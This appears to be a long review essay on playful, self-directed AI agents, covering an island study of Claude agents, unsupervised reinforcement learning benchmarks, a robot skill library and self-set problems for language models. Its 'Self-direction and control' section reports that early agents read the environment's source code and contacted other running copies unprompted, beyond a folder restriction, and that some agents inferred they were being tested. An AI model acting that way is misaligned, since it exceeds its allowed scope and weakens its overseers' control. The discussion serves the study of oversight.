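The juggling record shows how hard it is to read motives from behaviour. Agent 10 wrote a program to keep two blocks in the air, which reported fifty successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed that this was impossible and worked out that it had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. It corrected its notes and tried again with proper waits, completing ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. By then it had built a monument to an earlier record of ten cycles, which was probably mostly false as well.

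The monument seems to me better evidence of play than the audit. Cloos and colleagues reasonably present the audit as a stark example of activity for its own sake, since nobody else would have known or cared. But a good coding assistant also checks implausible results, and its training rewards it for doing so.

### Scoring playfulness

The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5, score how playful the agents were. It received the records of three ten-hour runs at a time, one each from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, with the names removed. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on the four signs, using examples of human play as a scale. For self-imposed rules, a person who moves a ball towards a target without adding any rule scores 0, one who decides that the ball must bounce exactly three times before each attempt scores 50, and one who follows a whole system of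 boundaries, restarts and scoring conditions scores 100. Talk did not count unless the agent also did something on the island.

Opus 4.7's total score across all its episodes was about five times Haiku's on each sign, with Sonnet in between. However, a model that does more will have a higher total even if each episode is no more playful. The judge also belongs to the same family as the models it judged, and may be biased toward the kind of thing they do.

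For a second comparison, the same researchers ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. A judge then reviewed every thirty-hour run and listed any playful episodes, and was explicitly allowed to find none.

| Model | Runs | Playful episodes | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |

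The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents also did a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. But each model ran inside its own company's coding tool, so some of the difference could come from the tools.

In the list of episodes, a new goal that the agent set itself could count as play even if it involved no unnecessary rule. The first entry, for example, is an agent's five-hour struggle to climb the Spire. By that broad standard, the robot arm of Forestier and colleagues might also qualify, since it kept choosing new places to send a tennis ball. The episodes of make-believe are harder to match with anything the earlier robots did.

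### What the thirty hours were worth

After the free time, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen Opus agents four tasks on a fresh copy of the island, with an hour for each. Thirteen new agents with the same model and instructions did the same tasks, but their memory files contained only the advice on note-taking.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
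| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-block towers, so building a third requires knowing about the rock. Almost all the experienced agents knew about it. Building the tallest tower takes less specialised knowledge, and the researchers suggest a new agent may be able to learn it within the hour.

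New agents could also make discoveries during a test. One of them built two towers, noted that twelve blocks were not enough for a third, and declared the task complete. It then used its remaining time to try what it called a fun challenge, fetching the rock from a platform. When it put the rock down, it noticed a new cube, so it threw the rock on purpose and ended up with at least five towers. The agent would have stopped at two if it had worked only on the task.

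Comparing agents with thirty hours of experience to agents with none shows that the agents' notes were useful, but not that play was a good way to produce them. An agent told to survey the island and write a manual might have done just as well in five hours. Every test also took place on the island where the agents had practised, with the same objects, so the scores don't show whether the experience would help anywhere else.

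### Removing a skill by deleting a note

The experienced and new agents differed only in their files. All ran on Claude Opus 4.7, whose weights stayed the same throughout, and nothing calculated a reward, so this was not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The agents' behaviour changed because they read their own notes at the start of each session, much as Voyager improved at Minecraft by adding programs to a library.

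Researchers can delete one piece of this kind of learning and see what happens. Cloos and colleagues did this with three agents. For each agent, they erased every mention of one technique or claim from both memory files, then ran the original and the edited version five times on each of the four tasks.

Without its notes on making cubes from the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its results on the other tasks did not change. This is strong evidence that the skill was stored in the notes. Removing one skill from the weights of a neural network without affecting others would be hard.

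Agent 7 knew about the rock but was among the weakest tower builders, because it had recorded, falsely, that the command for putting blocks down could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them into place. After the researchers erased this belief, the agent's tallest towers were significantly taller. On the project's website, Cloos and colleagues call a belief like this a superstition and report that it cut one agent's tower count about tenfold.

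A true note can also hurt an agent's performance. Agent 1 knew that a block thrown mid-jump goes much higher. Without this knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it did better at moving many objects there. The researchers think it went back to placing objects by hand, which is slow but seldom misses.

These results concern three agents that the researchers selected. Running the same memory five times shows reliably what that memory does, but not how often thirty hours of free time will leave an agent with a harmful belief. The instructions told every agent to rewrite a claim as soon as it proved wrong. That only helps if the agent tests the claim again, and an agent that has recorded jumping as useless has no reason to jump. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their discoveries, since different agents recorded different errors.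 The files would also need some pruning, because they grew at a roughly steady rate through the thirty hours and the agents rarely deleted anything.

### A throw that the designers had not planned

The researchers built the island with most of the useful techniques in mind, but they did not know about throwing a block in mid-jump. Agent 1 found this technique in its sixth hour. It had thrown a block to a height of 19.55 units while standing still, and it expected a throw from a jump to reach about 26 because the block would start higher. The block reached 32.24.

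The agent first checked its figure for the height of its jump and found it was wrong, but correcting it did not explain the extra height. It then proposed that the block takes on some of the thrower's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should go lower than one thrown from standing, whereas if only the higher starting point mattered, it should go higher. The agent wrote down its prediction, threw the block while falling, and measured 16.27, which is lower than the throw from standing.

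The island's code confirms the explanation. The speed and direction of a thrown object are

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v_body

where s is the chosen speed, d is the chosen direction, u points straight up, and v_body is the movement of the thrower. The last term adds 35% of the thrower's own velocity, which is positive on the way up and negative on the way down. The researchers had never asked for this term. GPT-5.5 had added it while writing the island's code from their description.

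Six of the thirteen Opus agents made this discovery and tested it properly. None of the thirteen Sonnet or thirteen Haiku agents did, but they had only ten hours. Only three of the Opus agents had found it by then, which is a small difference.

The agents were less careful about limiting their conclusions to what their evidence supported. Agent 9 recorded that a block takes on all of the thrower's velocity, when the true share is about a third. Agent 1 later tried several delays between jumping and throwing, and called the shortest one optimal without having tried anything shorter. An Eko agent attributed the ring's long flights to aerodynamics, although the island has no air. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge this pattern. Their agents were good at designing tests and noticing regularities, but worse at distinguishing what they had established from what they had imagined.

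### Playing, or playing the part

Language models are trained to predict text, including a great deal about people on desert islands. Basketball, memorials and constellations all come from human culture, and a model might produce them because a character in a desert-island story would. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley who studies exploration in children and in AI, raised a related concern with MIT Technology Review. RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), a Chinese reprint of the magazine's article, reports that Yiu was impressed by the study but wanted more evidence about cognition and motivation. Yiu argued that behaviour alone cannot rule out the possibility that the models were trying to comply with their prompts and imitating people.

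The article's description of the set-up also supports this. The SOUL.md file described the agents as curious, and they often did nothing until an automatic message restarted them.

To test the effect of the file, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without it and cut the rest of the instructions to little more than the locations of the folder and the island's controls. These agents took up about as wide a range of activities as the original thirteen. The description of Eko as curious and easily bored therefore probably did not make the agents build and climb, although five runs could miss a moderate effect.

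The shorter instructions did not remove the automatic messages. These messages account for part of the persistence that stands out in a summary of thirty hours, because without them the assistant would often have ended its turn. They don't explain why an agent chose bowling over doing nothing, since a full stop was an acceptable reply and some agents gave it.

Changing the instructions cannot remove what the model learned in training. Nathan Cloos, one of the researchers, conceded to the magazine that the behaviour could all be role-play, but argued that the play was more than a fantasy because it also helped the agents learn. *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes Phillip Isola, another of the researchers, as saying that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play". He described it as an artefact that learned from human culture and from the engineers who trained it. Burghardt, whose criteria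 the study uses, agreed that the behaviour meets some of them.

I think the task scores are evidence against a different objection from Yiu's. They rule out the idea that the agents only produced stories about exploring, because the agents could not have built sixteen towers that way. They also make it unlikely that the agents were repeating their training data, since the island was new and its rule for throwing objects existed nowhere else. But agents that were only acting the part of someone playing would also have learned from what they did on the island, so their scores would look the same as those of agents that were really playing.

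The signs of play are useful in animals partly because an animal, such as a young monkey repeating a harmless version of a fight, can't be imitating a description of play. A language model can imitate such descriptions, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence. This difference may not matter to a user who only cares about the towers, but it matters for the comparison with children. Cloos and colleagues claim only that the behaviour has the form of play, and leave open what produces it and whether the agent experiences anything.

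### Agents with nothing but a notebook

Two earlier studies also left language models without a task, but did not place them on an island. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran six models from four companies, three times each, with a memory and a way to send messages to an operator. The agents followed three patterns: some organised projects that ran over many cycles, some investigated their own thinking as if it were an experiment, and some wrote about their own nature. The pattern depended strongly on the model, and certain models followed the same one in all three runs.

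As in the island study, the results depended on the model. The subject matter differed, probably because of the agents' surroundings. An agent with only its memory and a silent operator has little to investigate except itself, whereas Eko could investigate a rock. Cloos and colleagues saw a hint of this influence in their early runs, before they sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer. Some agents worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

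*LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, by Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), describes an agent closer in design to Eko, which keeps its memory in files and thinks up its own tasks. But the program has an explicit step that prompts this agent for a new task, whereas Eko invented tasks without being asked. The agent also has no body and works in a folder of files. It could propose tasks, solve them and reuse what it had stored, but it tended to propose similar tasks again and was sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

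These studies do not establish that asking makes an agent repetitive, because they used different models and Eko had a physical world that responded in unexpected ways. Eko's variety also came partly from hourly restarts, without which it tended to go idle, and from a log of what it had already done. A fair test would put the same model on the island and in an empty folder, with the same memory and the same restarts.

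### Self-direction and control

Cloos and colleagues warn about their own work that play, because it is self-initiated, can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They want an agent to explore freely in suitable places but follow instructions strictly everywhere else, such as when it controls a car on the road or a robot in a factory. Training a model only to be more playful could upset that balance.

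The researchers' early runs show that the concern is practical. Before the researchers isolated the agents, some read the source code that defined the island, unprompted, and some found other copies of the experiment running on the same computer and began to interact with them, also unprompted. In the main runs, the researchers told each agent to work only inside its own folder. If the early agents had the same rule, they broke it. For an agent told to be curious and explore, the code is another part of the world, and reading it reveals more than exploring the beach. The researchers then put each agent in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer with its own files and no network connection except to the island.

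Schmidhuber had warned years earlier against letting a general version of PowerPlay loose on a network. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, described the underlying difficulty as a tension between control and creativity. People build open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a final goal, because they want results that nobody could have specified in advance. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance everything such a system should be prevented from doing. The agents that threw mid-jump and read the source code both found something their designers had not anticipated, but the throw was a useful discovery, while reading the code spoiled the experiment.

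Eko is easier to supervise than most of the agents in this field because it leaves a record in English. The researchers could replay every movement, read what the agent had written before it acted, and delete a belief they didn't like. This is an advantage over a robot whose skills are spread through a network's weights, as long as what Eko writes reflects what drives its behaviour.

The study did not test whether thirty hours of freedom made the agents less obedient. They did pursue the four tasks they were later given, and mostly did better than agents without the experience. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had no reason to refuse a task such as building a tower. A harder test would interrupt an agent in the middle of a project it had chosen, ask it to take the project apart for someone else's purposes, and compare its response with that of an agent that had never had free time.

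## Tests of whether self-directed practice helps with user-given tasks

The tests on the island compared agents that had no experience to agents that had played. To tell whether self-directed practice is worthwhile, researchers also have to compare it with other uses of the same time.

### Play first, test later

The usual experiment has two phases. In the free-play phase, the agent acts without external reward and keeps what it learns. Researchers then give it a task with a reward and measure how well it does, often after letting it practice the task briefly.

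The meaning of a good result depends on the comparison. If the agent beats one that never played, its experience was useful. If it also beats one that played at random for the same amount of time, its way of choosing what to practise was useful. A user deciding whether to spend part of a training budget on free play also needs to compare the agent with one that spent the whole budget on the user's task.

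An agent can carry its experience into the task in several ways:

| What the agent keeps | How it uses it on the task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Continues training from them instead of from random weights | The weights may encode habits that suit free play and nothing else |
| A world model, which predicts the results of actions | Tries out actions in the model before taking them | The model may be wrong about situations the agent never reached |
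| A menu of skills | Tries each skill and continues with the best | The menu may lack the right one |
| A library of code | Calls saved functions from new programs | The agent may call a function that doesn't fit |

Some studies measure how much task practice the agent needs to reach a given score, and others measure its score after a fixed amount of practice. The strictest measure is success at the first attempt, without any practice on the task.

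### A benchmark that free play did not solve

By 2021 researchers had proposed many internal rewards but had tested them with different learning algorithms on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm with a three-fingered gripper. Each body has four tasks, such as standing, running or reaching for a particular spot.

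In a benchmark by Laskin and colleagues, an agent plays with one body for up to 2 million steps, then has 100,000 steps to learn one of that body's tasks. They count the benchmark as solved if the agent performs about as well as one trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

All eight methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, so only the internal reward differed. Knowledge-based methods reward prediction error or disagreement among models. They include RND and the learned-feature curiosity of Pathak and colleagues. Data-based methods reward variety in the states an agent visits. Competence-based methods, such as DIAYN, mostly teach the agent skills that an observer can tell apart. The agents received either exact positions and speeds or camera images.

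No method solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40 to 70% of the target. When agents received exact positions, an agent that started from random weights and had never played was competitive with most of the agents that had played. Free play helped more when they received camera images, which suggests that part of its value was in learning to interpret the images. The knowledge-based and data-based methods did reasonably well. The competence-based methods did worse, and none had the best average score on any of the twelve tasks.

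More practice often failed to help. Laskin and colleagues saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of free play, then trained every saved version on the tasks. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer play brought no improvement or made the agents worse. They called this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods, but suspected it might be partly because they reused the experience simply by continuing to train from the saved weights.

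### Keep the model, discard the critic

Later work supported that suspicion. The agents in the benchmark had two main networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. After free play, both reflect the internal reward. A critic trained on surprise rates unfamiliar situations highly, which helps little once the robot is rewarded for running.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) also gave the agents a world model. The model's predictions remain useful when the reward changes, because pushing a leg back moves the body forward whatever the task. The agent can then learn a new task largely by practicing in the model. The table shows scores on the camera-image version of the benchmark after 100,000 steps on each task, as a share of a directly trained agent's score.

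| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No free play, no world model | 18% |
| No free play, world model | 28% |
| Free play, no world model | 39% |
| Free play, world model (Plan2Explore) | 77% |
| Free play, world model, selective reuse and extra planning | 94% |

The agent in the last row also used a different internal reward. When the researchers combined Plan2Explore's original reward with the same selective reuse and planning, it reached 89%, so most of the final improvement came from how the agent used its experience. The 94% is an average, and results varied by task. The best agent outscored a directly trained agent on the walker's flip (938 to 778) but did worse when the four-legged robot had to run (642 to 904).

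Rajeswar and colleagues tested which parts of the agent were worth keeping by carrying over different combinations of them. Keeping the world model helped most, and keeping the critic consistently made results worse. Keeping the actor helped the four-legged robot a great deal and the walker slightly, but made the arm's results worse. The legged robots earn some reward at almost every step, so an actor that already moves vigorously soon learns which movements earn reward. The arm earns reward only near its target, and an actor that has learned to travel far from its starting point may keep missing it.

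When agents had a world model, longer free play generally improved results for every family of methods. This suggests that the disappointing trend of 2021 had more to do with what the agents kept from their experience than with the experience itself. Curiosity was not always the best way to gather that experience, since on the arm, random actions and competence-based rewards worked better than rewards for novelty or variety.

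The test also favored agents that had played first, because the robot and its surroundings hardly changed between free play and the task. The researchers therefore altered two walking tasks by adding delays, noise and changes to the robot's body. Under mild and moderate changes, a four-legged robot that had played in the ordinary version did better after 100,000 steps in the altered one than an agent trained directly there for 1 million steps. Even so, Rajeswar and colleagues called for new benchmarks in which the appearance and physics of the world change between free play and the task.

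### Stacking blocks at the first attempt

Running and reaching involve little besides the robot's own body. A robot that has to handle objects seldom touches them by chance, so it can spend most of its free play waving its arm in empty space. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) addressed this problem with a world model that treats each object separately.

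One network in the model predicts how an object will move, and another predicts how any two objects affect each other. The model uses the same networks for every object, so the robot learns something about all the objects by pushing one block. The robot trains several copies of the model and plans actions that lead to situations where their predictions disagree. Because it plans several steps ahead, it can move toward an object even when it has no prediction to test until it gets there.

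In the free-play phase, a simulated robot arm began to move blocks regularly after 8 rounds of 2,000 steps and to lift them after about 30 rounds. It later threw blocks and turned them over. The researchers then stopped all learning and gave the arm tasks, each defined by a reward formula. It used the same planner to look for actions that would score well on each formula. It could stack blocks, throw them, flip them and put them in chosen places without practice on those tasks.

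A simpler test compared the structured model with an ordinary one, using a ball-shaped agent that had to push four objects to one spot. After 100 rounds of free play, the agent moved 70% of the objects to the target with the structured model and 8% with the ordinary one. After 250 rounds, it moved about 90% with either model, so the structured model needed much less practice but did no better in the end. With the structured model, the agent could also handle three or five objects, moving 93% of them to the target in each case. The ordinary model could not attempt this because its inputs had a fixed size.

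Sancaktar and colleagues also checked whether the recorded play was useful without the planner. They rescored the records for a new task, moving one object to a target, and trained a separate policy on them. The policy succeeded 90% of the time when trained on records from the structured agent, 20% with records from the agent that used an ordinary model, and about 6% with records from three standard curiosity methods. This is good evidence that the quality of free play matters, not only how the agent uses it afterwards.

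This robot would still be awkward for a household user because someone has to write each task as a formula, and long tasks are difficult because the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The simulation also gave the robot the exact position of every object. As with the robot arm of Forestier and colleagues, the designers had already divided the world into objects to track.

### The benchmarks in 2026

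By 2026 the simpler body-control tasks could no longer separate the best methods. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let world-model agents of the same kind play, each with one of 24 internal rewards. On 25 control tasks where the agents received readings from their body's own sensors, many of them matched a directly trained agent without any practice aimed at the task.

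"Without practice" is only partly accurate here, because a separate part of the agent could learn from the task's reward and rehearse the task inside the agent's world model. The reward did not influence the world model itself or what the agent explored. But the agent still had information about what the task rewarded, which a user would have to supply in some form.

Craftax is a fast version of Crafter, the game in which Lidayan and colleagues compared people with agents. It was much harder than the control tasks, and the best agent reached 51% of the directly trained agent's score. Many rewards for variety and distinguishable skills beat random exploration on the control tasks but not in Craftax. Curiosity rewards did best overall, though no single reward was best everywhere, and plain prediction error often did as well as more elaborate versions.

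Keller and colleagues then trained the Craftax agents on the game's own score for 500,000 steps. Each agent kept its world model and the record of its free play but started with a new policy. During free play, the best agent had used a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies a state's novelty within the current episode by its unfamiliarity over the agent's whole life, as measured by RND. That agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent without free play, which needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

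In games like this, free play gives an agent a large head start. The choice of measure also matters, because in a test with the walker, the reward that saved the most task practice did not lead to the highest score after a fixed amount of practice.

*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why saved weights alone can be a poor starting point for a user's task. In its experiments, agents explored small mazes using several established internal rewards. Many visited most of the maze over the whole of training but finished with a policy that stayed in one part of it. A reward for novelty pushes the agent out of a region once the region becomes familiar, so the final policy reflects only the region the agent explored last. If the user's reward lies elsewhere, the agent has to find its way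 back there.

Their alternative, ROVER, rewards the policy for spreading its time over everything it can reach. In a maze with a few separate rooms, this amounts to minimising

J = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

where each d is the share of time spent in one room, with later steps counting for less. With four rooms, an even split gives J = 0.25, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.52. In the mazes, ROVER's final policy could cover every position in roughly a tenth of the steps that ROVER had needed when it started from nothing. That is a useful starting point for a task whose reward appears only when the agent reaches the goal, although Pratticò and colleagues tested it only in small worlds with four possible moves.

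Tests have begun to include the variety that Rajeswar and colleagues asked for. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains a policy on self-imposed goals and evaluates it on grid worlds drawn from sets of a million combinations of goals, rules and starting objects. It separately measures how well the policy explores, how fast it adapts and whether it is a good starting point for longer training. The designers still choose which features of a situation can serve as goals during free play, and that choice affects how hard the later tasks are.

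### A robot that saves its skills as programs

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), a system in which language models write programs to control a robot. During free play, one part of the system proposes tasks. Another part plans a solution, writes the program, runs it and checks each step. If an attempt fails, the system diagnoses the failure and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. A third part saves useful pieces of code.

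The proposer lists several tasks that suit the objects in view, and a formula then chooses among them:

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

The number r estimates how reliably the robot can use the skills the task needs, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Novelty is the average of 1/√(N + 1) over the task's object-skill pairs, where N is the number of earlier attempts with each pair. A pair the robot has never tried gives 1, and one it has tried three times gives 0.5.

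| Success rate r | 4r(1 − r) | Score if untried | Score after three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The formula gives the highest scores to skills that work about half the time, and it scores a nearly hopeless task the same as a nearly mastered one. Zhang and colleagues connect it with Kidd and colleagues' finding that infants looked longest at moderately surprising events. Unlike learning progress, the formula doesn't measure whether the robot is improving, so a task that succeeds half the time by luck would get the highest difficulty score. Only the novelty term would eventually lower that task's priority.

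In one round, the robot faced a cabinet with an open drawer, a cloth and a box of tissues. Closing the drawer and opening it further each scored 0.36, because the system rated the skills they needed at 0.9. Putting the cloth in the drawer scored 0.19, since no saved skill matched it. Lifting the tissue box scored highest, at 0.62. The robot's lifting function had worked in 5 of 12 uses, but the system used a cautious estimate of 0.19 to allow for the small number of trials. The robot then tried to lift the box four times and failed each time, which led the system to propose a new function for centring the grip.

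Every new function enters the library as experimental. It becomes verified after at least three uses with a success rate of 50% or more. If it has worked no more than 20% of the time after ten uses, the system hides it from later plans. Separate notes record what went wrong in failed attempts. In one run of 50 rounds, the library grew to 27 functions.

Some of these functions stayed useful long after the system wrote them. In its second round, the robot failed to open the drawer of a side table, and the system wrote one function to find which way to pull and another to choose a suitable grip. The robot later used both to pull a drawer during free play and to open a cabinet in the final tests. This is close to what people hope play will achieve, since nobody had asked the robot to open anything when it first worked on the problem.

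### How much of the improvement came from play

After RATs had played freely for 50 rounds in a simulator called LIBERO-PRO, the researchers froze its library and gave it 60 tasks it had not practised. It succeeded in 43.8% of trials, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0, an existing system that also writes robot programs. But RATs also plans, checks and retries more thoroughly than CaP-Agent0, which would give it an advantage even without play.

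Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the executor and the skill library by testing each of two executors with three different libraries. The basic executor is CaP-Agent0, and the full executor is from RATs. Random play also lasted 50 rounds and saved skills in the same way, but the system picked its practice tasks at random.

| Free play | Basic executor | Full executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
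| Randomly chosen tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by the score | 32.3% | 44.3% |

The bottom right figure is slightly higher than the headline 43.8% because this comparison used five trials per task instead of ten with the full executor. Better execution alone raised success by 13.1 points and curious play then added 8.0, so more than half of the improvement came from better execution.

Curious play added 9.1 points to the basic executor, which is still a substantial gain given that the underlying language model never changed. Random play added only 1.5 points, which supports the idea that the choice of practice tasks matters. With the full executor, curious play led random play by 6.0 points, but that lead is less certain because chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points with 300 trials on each side. A second free-play phase might also have produced a better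 or worse library, and the 8-point estimate does not account for that variation.

Most of the benefit came from tasks in which the objects varied, where the library raised the basic executor's success from 27% to 51% in one group and from 31% to 47% in another. The gains were much smaller in the four groups that tested changes of goal or spatial arrangement, and one group showed none.

In the other simulator, MolmoSpaces, RATs raised the success rate from 21.0% to 38.0%. The full executor without play reached 32.8%, so play added about 5 points. The researchers did not compare curious play with random play in this simulator.

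### A different simulator and a real robot

To test whether the results of free play were useful outside the place where the agent played, the researchers gave the LIBERO-PRO library to the basic executor in RoboSuite, a simulator that RATs had never used. Average success over seven tasks rose from 40.3% to 49.1%. The largest gain was in lifting an object with two arms, from 5 successes in 50 attempts to 17, although the robot had practised with only one arm. Fitting a nut onto a peg failed every time with or without the library.

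On a physical robot, the same library raised success at picking up a cube and putting a cube in a bowl from 24 of 80 trials to 31 of 80. This is a gain of 8.8 percentage points, but with so few trials the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 23. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that play in LIBERO-PRO helps on real hardware.

A second test on the physical robot gives better evidence. With the library from MolmoSpaces, success on two tasks, swapping two cubes and closing a drawer, rose from 2 of 60 trials to 15 of 60, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The robot still failed three times out of four, too often to be of much practical use. But the improvement is more impressive than the success rate suggests, because the robot had never played in the real world and nobody had retrained any network.

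### When the examiner also sets the exercises

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), an agent built on the Gemini model that acts in three-dimensional games, stores what it learns from practice in its network weights instead of a library. It gained its initial abilities from human demonstrations. It can then practise by itself in an unfamiliar game. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the attempts, and the next version of the agent trains on the recorded experience. This way, SIMA 2 learned to do things it had previously failed at, without further demonstrations.

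This removes the need for a person to write tests of success, which Sancaktar and colleagues' robots still required, but it also makes Gemini's judgement part of the reward. As with Voyager, a false report of success can teach the agent a mistake, and here it also raises the recorded score. Improvement on Gemini's tasks is therefore weaker evidence than improvement on tasks that people set and check. The gains also build on human demonstrations and what Gemini learned from human writing, so they don't show what free play could achieve alone.

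### When practice makes an agent worse

Practice can leave an agent worse off, which researchers call negative transfer. The discarded critics and the false notes that some agents kept on the island are two examples.

In MolmoSpaces, adding the learned library to the basic executor raised its success rate at closing things from 36% to 62%, but lowered its success rate at picking things up from 23% to 14%. In RoboSuite, successes at handing an object from one arm to the other fell from 12 in 50 to 10 in 50, too small a change to mean much. The drop in picking is more worrying because it also happened with the full executor, from 45% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues warn that a saved skill can do harm when it doesn't fit the task.

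A saved function makes one method easier to choose, even when a program written from scratch would suit the object better. RATs can demote a function that keeps failing, and in one run it hid a grasping function that had worked in only 6 of 26 uses. But the researchers froze the library before the tests, so the system could not demote functions that failed on the user's tasks. Letting it keep updating its records during the tests might reduce the harm.

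World models can also mislead an agent that rehearses in them for too long. Keller and colleagues let their agents rehearse a task inside the model after free play, before attempting it for real. For the simulated walker with camera images, more rehearsal improved both first attempts and later learning. In Craftax, increasing rehearsal from 5,000 to 50,000 training updates improved first attempts but made the agent slower to learn from real practice. At 500,000 updates, first attempts were no better and later learning was much worse.

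The researchers think the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor about those needed for further progress. For example, if an agent had rarely made a stone pickaxe, its model would poorly predict what it could do with one. Long rehearsal in that model would make the agent stick more to what it could already do. A user who tested only the first attempt would see an improvement but miss the damage to later progress.

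These cases are a reason to keep comparing against an agent without free play even after the average result looks good. The average can rise while performance on the one task a user cares about gets worse.

### What free play costs

Reports of faster learning usually count only the practice that comes after the user's task is known. In Craftax, the best agent needed 500,000 steps on the task to match 3.1 million steps of direct training, but it had already played for 5 million steps, for a total of 5.5 million. Direct training would have taken fewer steps for this one task. This fits the theorems about exploration, which show that preparing for any possible reward takes more experience than learning to earn a known one.

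Free play can pay for itself if one phase serves many tasks. Let P be the number of free-play steps, F the task practice an agent needs afterwards, and D the direct training it would need without free play. For n tasks, free play costs less when

P + nF < nD, or n > P / (D − F)

For Craftax, P / (D − F) is 5 / (3.1 − 0.5), or about 1.9, so two tasks would be enough if both benefited equally. But Craftax has only one score, so the experiment didn't test a second task. Pratticò and colleagues also describe free play as an upfront investment to spread over later tasks.

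Counting steps ignores that some experience often takes more time, supervision or risk to collect. Free play in a simulator can run overnight without anyone writing rewards or watching the robot, and a user who needs an answer within minutes may hardly care how many steps were taken beforehand. Sancaktar and colleagues estimate that their simulated arm had the equivalent of about six and a half hours of free play, short enough to consider on a real robot. But a real robot can wear out or break things, and Laskin and colleagues warn that agents exploring without external reward may harm themselves or their surroundings.

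The main expense for RATs is the language model. Fifty rounds of free play used about 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that such models process. In a sample of ten rounds, diagnosing failures took 40% of the tokens, writing programs took 29%, and proposing tasks took only about 2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the basic executor, which has no library, would have done better if it had used those tokens on the test tasks. The tokens used in free play came to about half a million for each of the 60 tasks, compared with the 1.6 million that the basic executor normally used per task. They therefore gave the basic executor 15 tries at each task instead of 10. Its success rate rose from 23.2% to 26.0%, while the executor with the library reached 32.3% with 10 tries. For this many tasks, free play improved success more than extra tries did.

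The answer could change for someone with fewer tasks. Spread over six tasks, the same free play would use 5 million tokens per task, about three times what the basic executor normally uses. More tries may also not be the best alternative use of those tokens. The system could have used its 50 rounds to practise the kinds of task the user was likely to set, and saved those skills in the same library. Agents that train directly do not always do better, since Bob solved block tasks on which some directly trained agents failed completely. But for a user who already knows roughly what they want, practice on similar tasks is the obvious alternative to free play, and the comparison with RATs did not include it.

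## Language models trained on problems they set themselves

RATs saved its skills as code and left its language model unchanged, but invented tasks can also train the model itself. Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on people to supply thousands of problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer. Since 2025, several groups have had the model write the problems as well. A proposer invents a problem and a solver attempts it, an arrangement that goes back to PowerPlay and the contest between Alice and Bob.

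### Three kinds of problem from one program

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to set problems and to solve them. They worry that experts can't keep writing enough good problems, and that problems written by humans would teach little to a model more capable than people.

Every problem in Absolute Zero comes from a short program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program returns the second-smallest number in a list. With the input 5, 2, 9, the output is 5. The solver might face any of these problems:

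- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The list 1, 5 would also be correct here.
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. It then has to work on examples that the solver has not seen.

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The model receives a problem type and a few of its own earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different.
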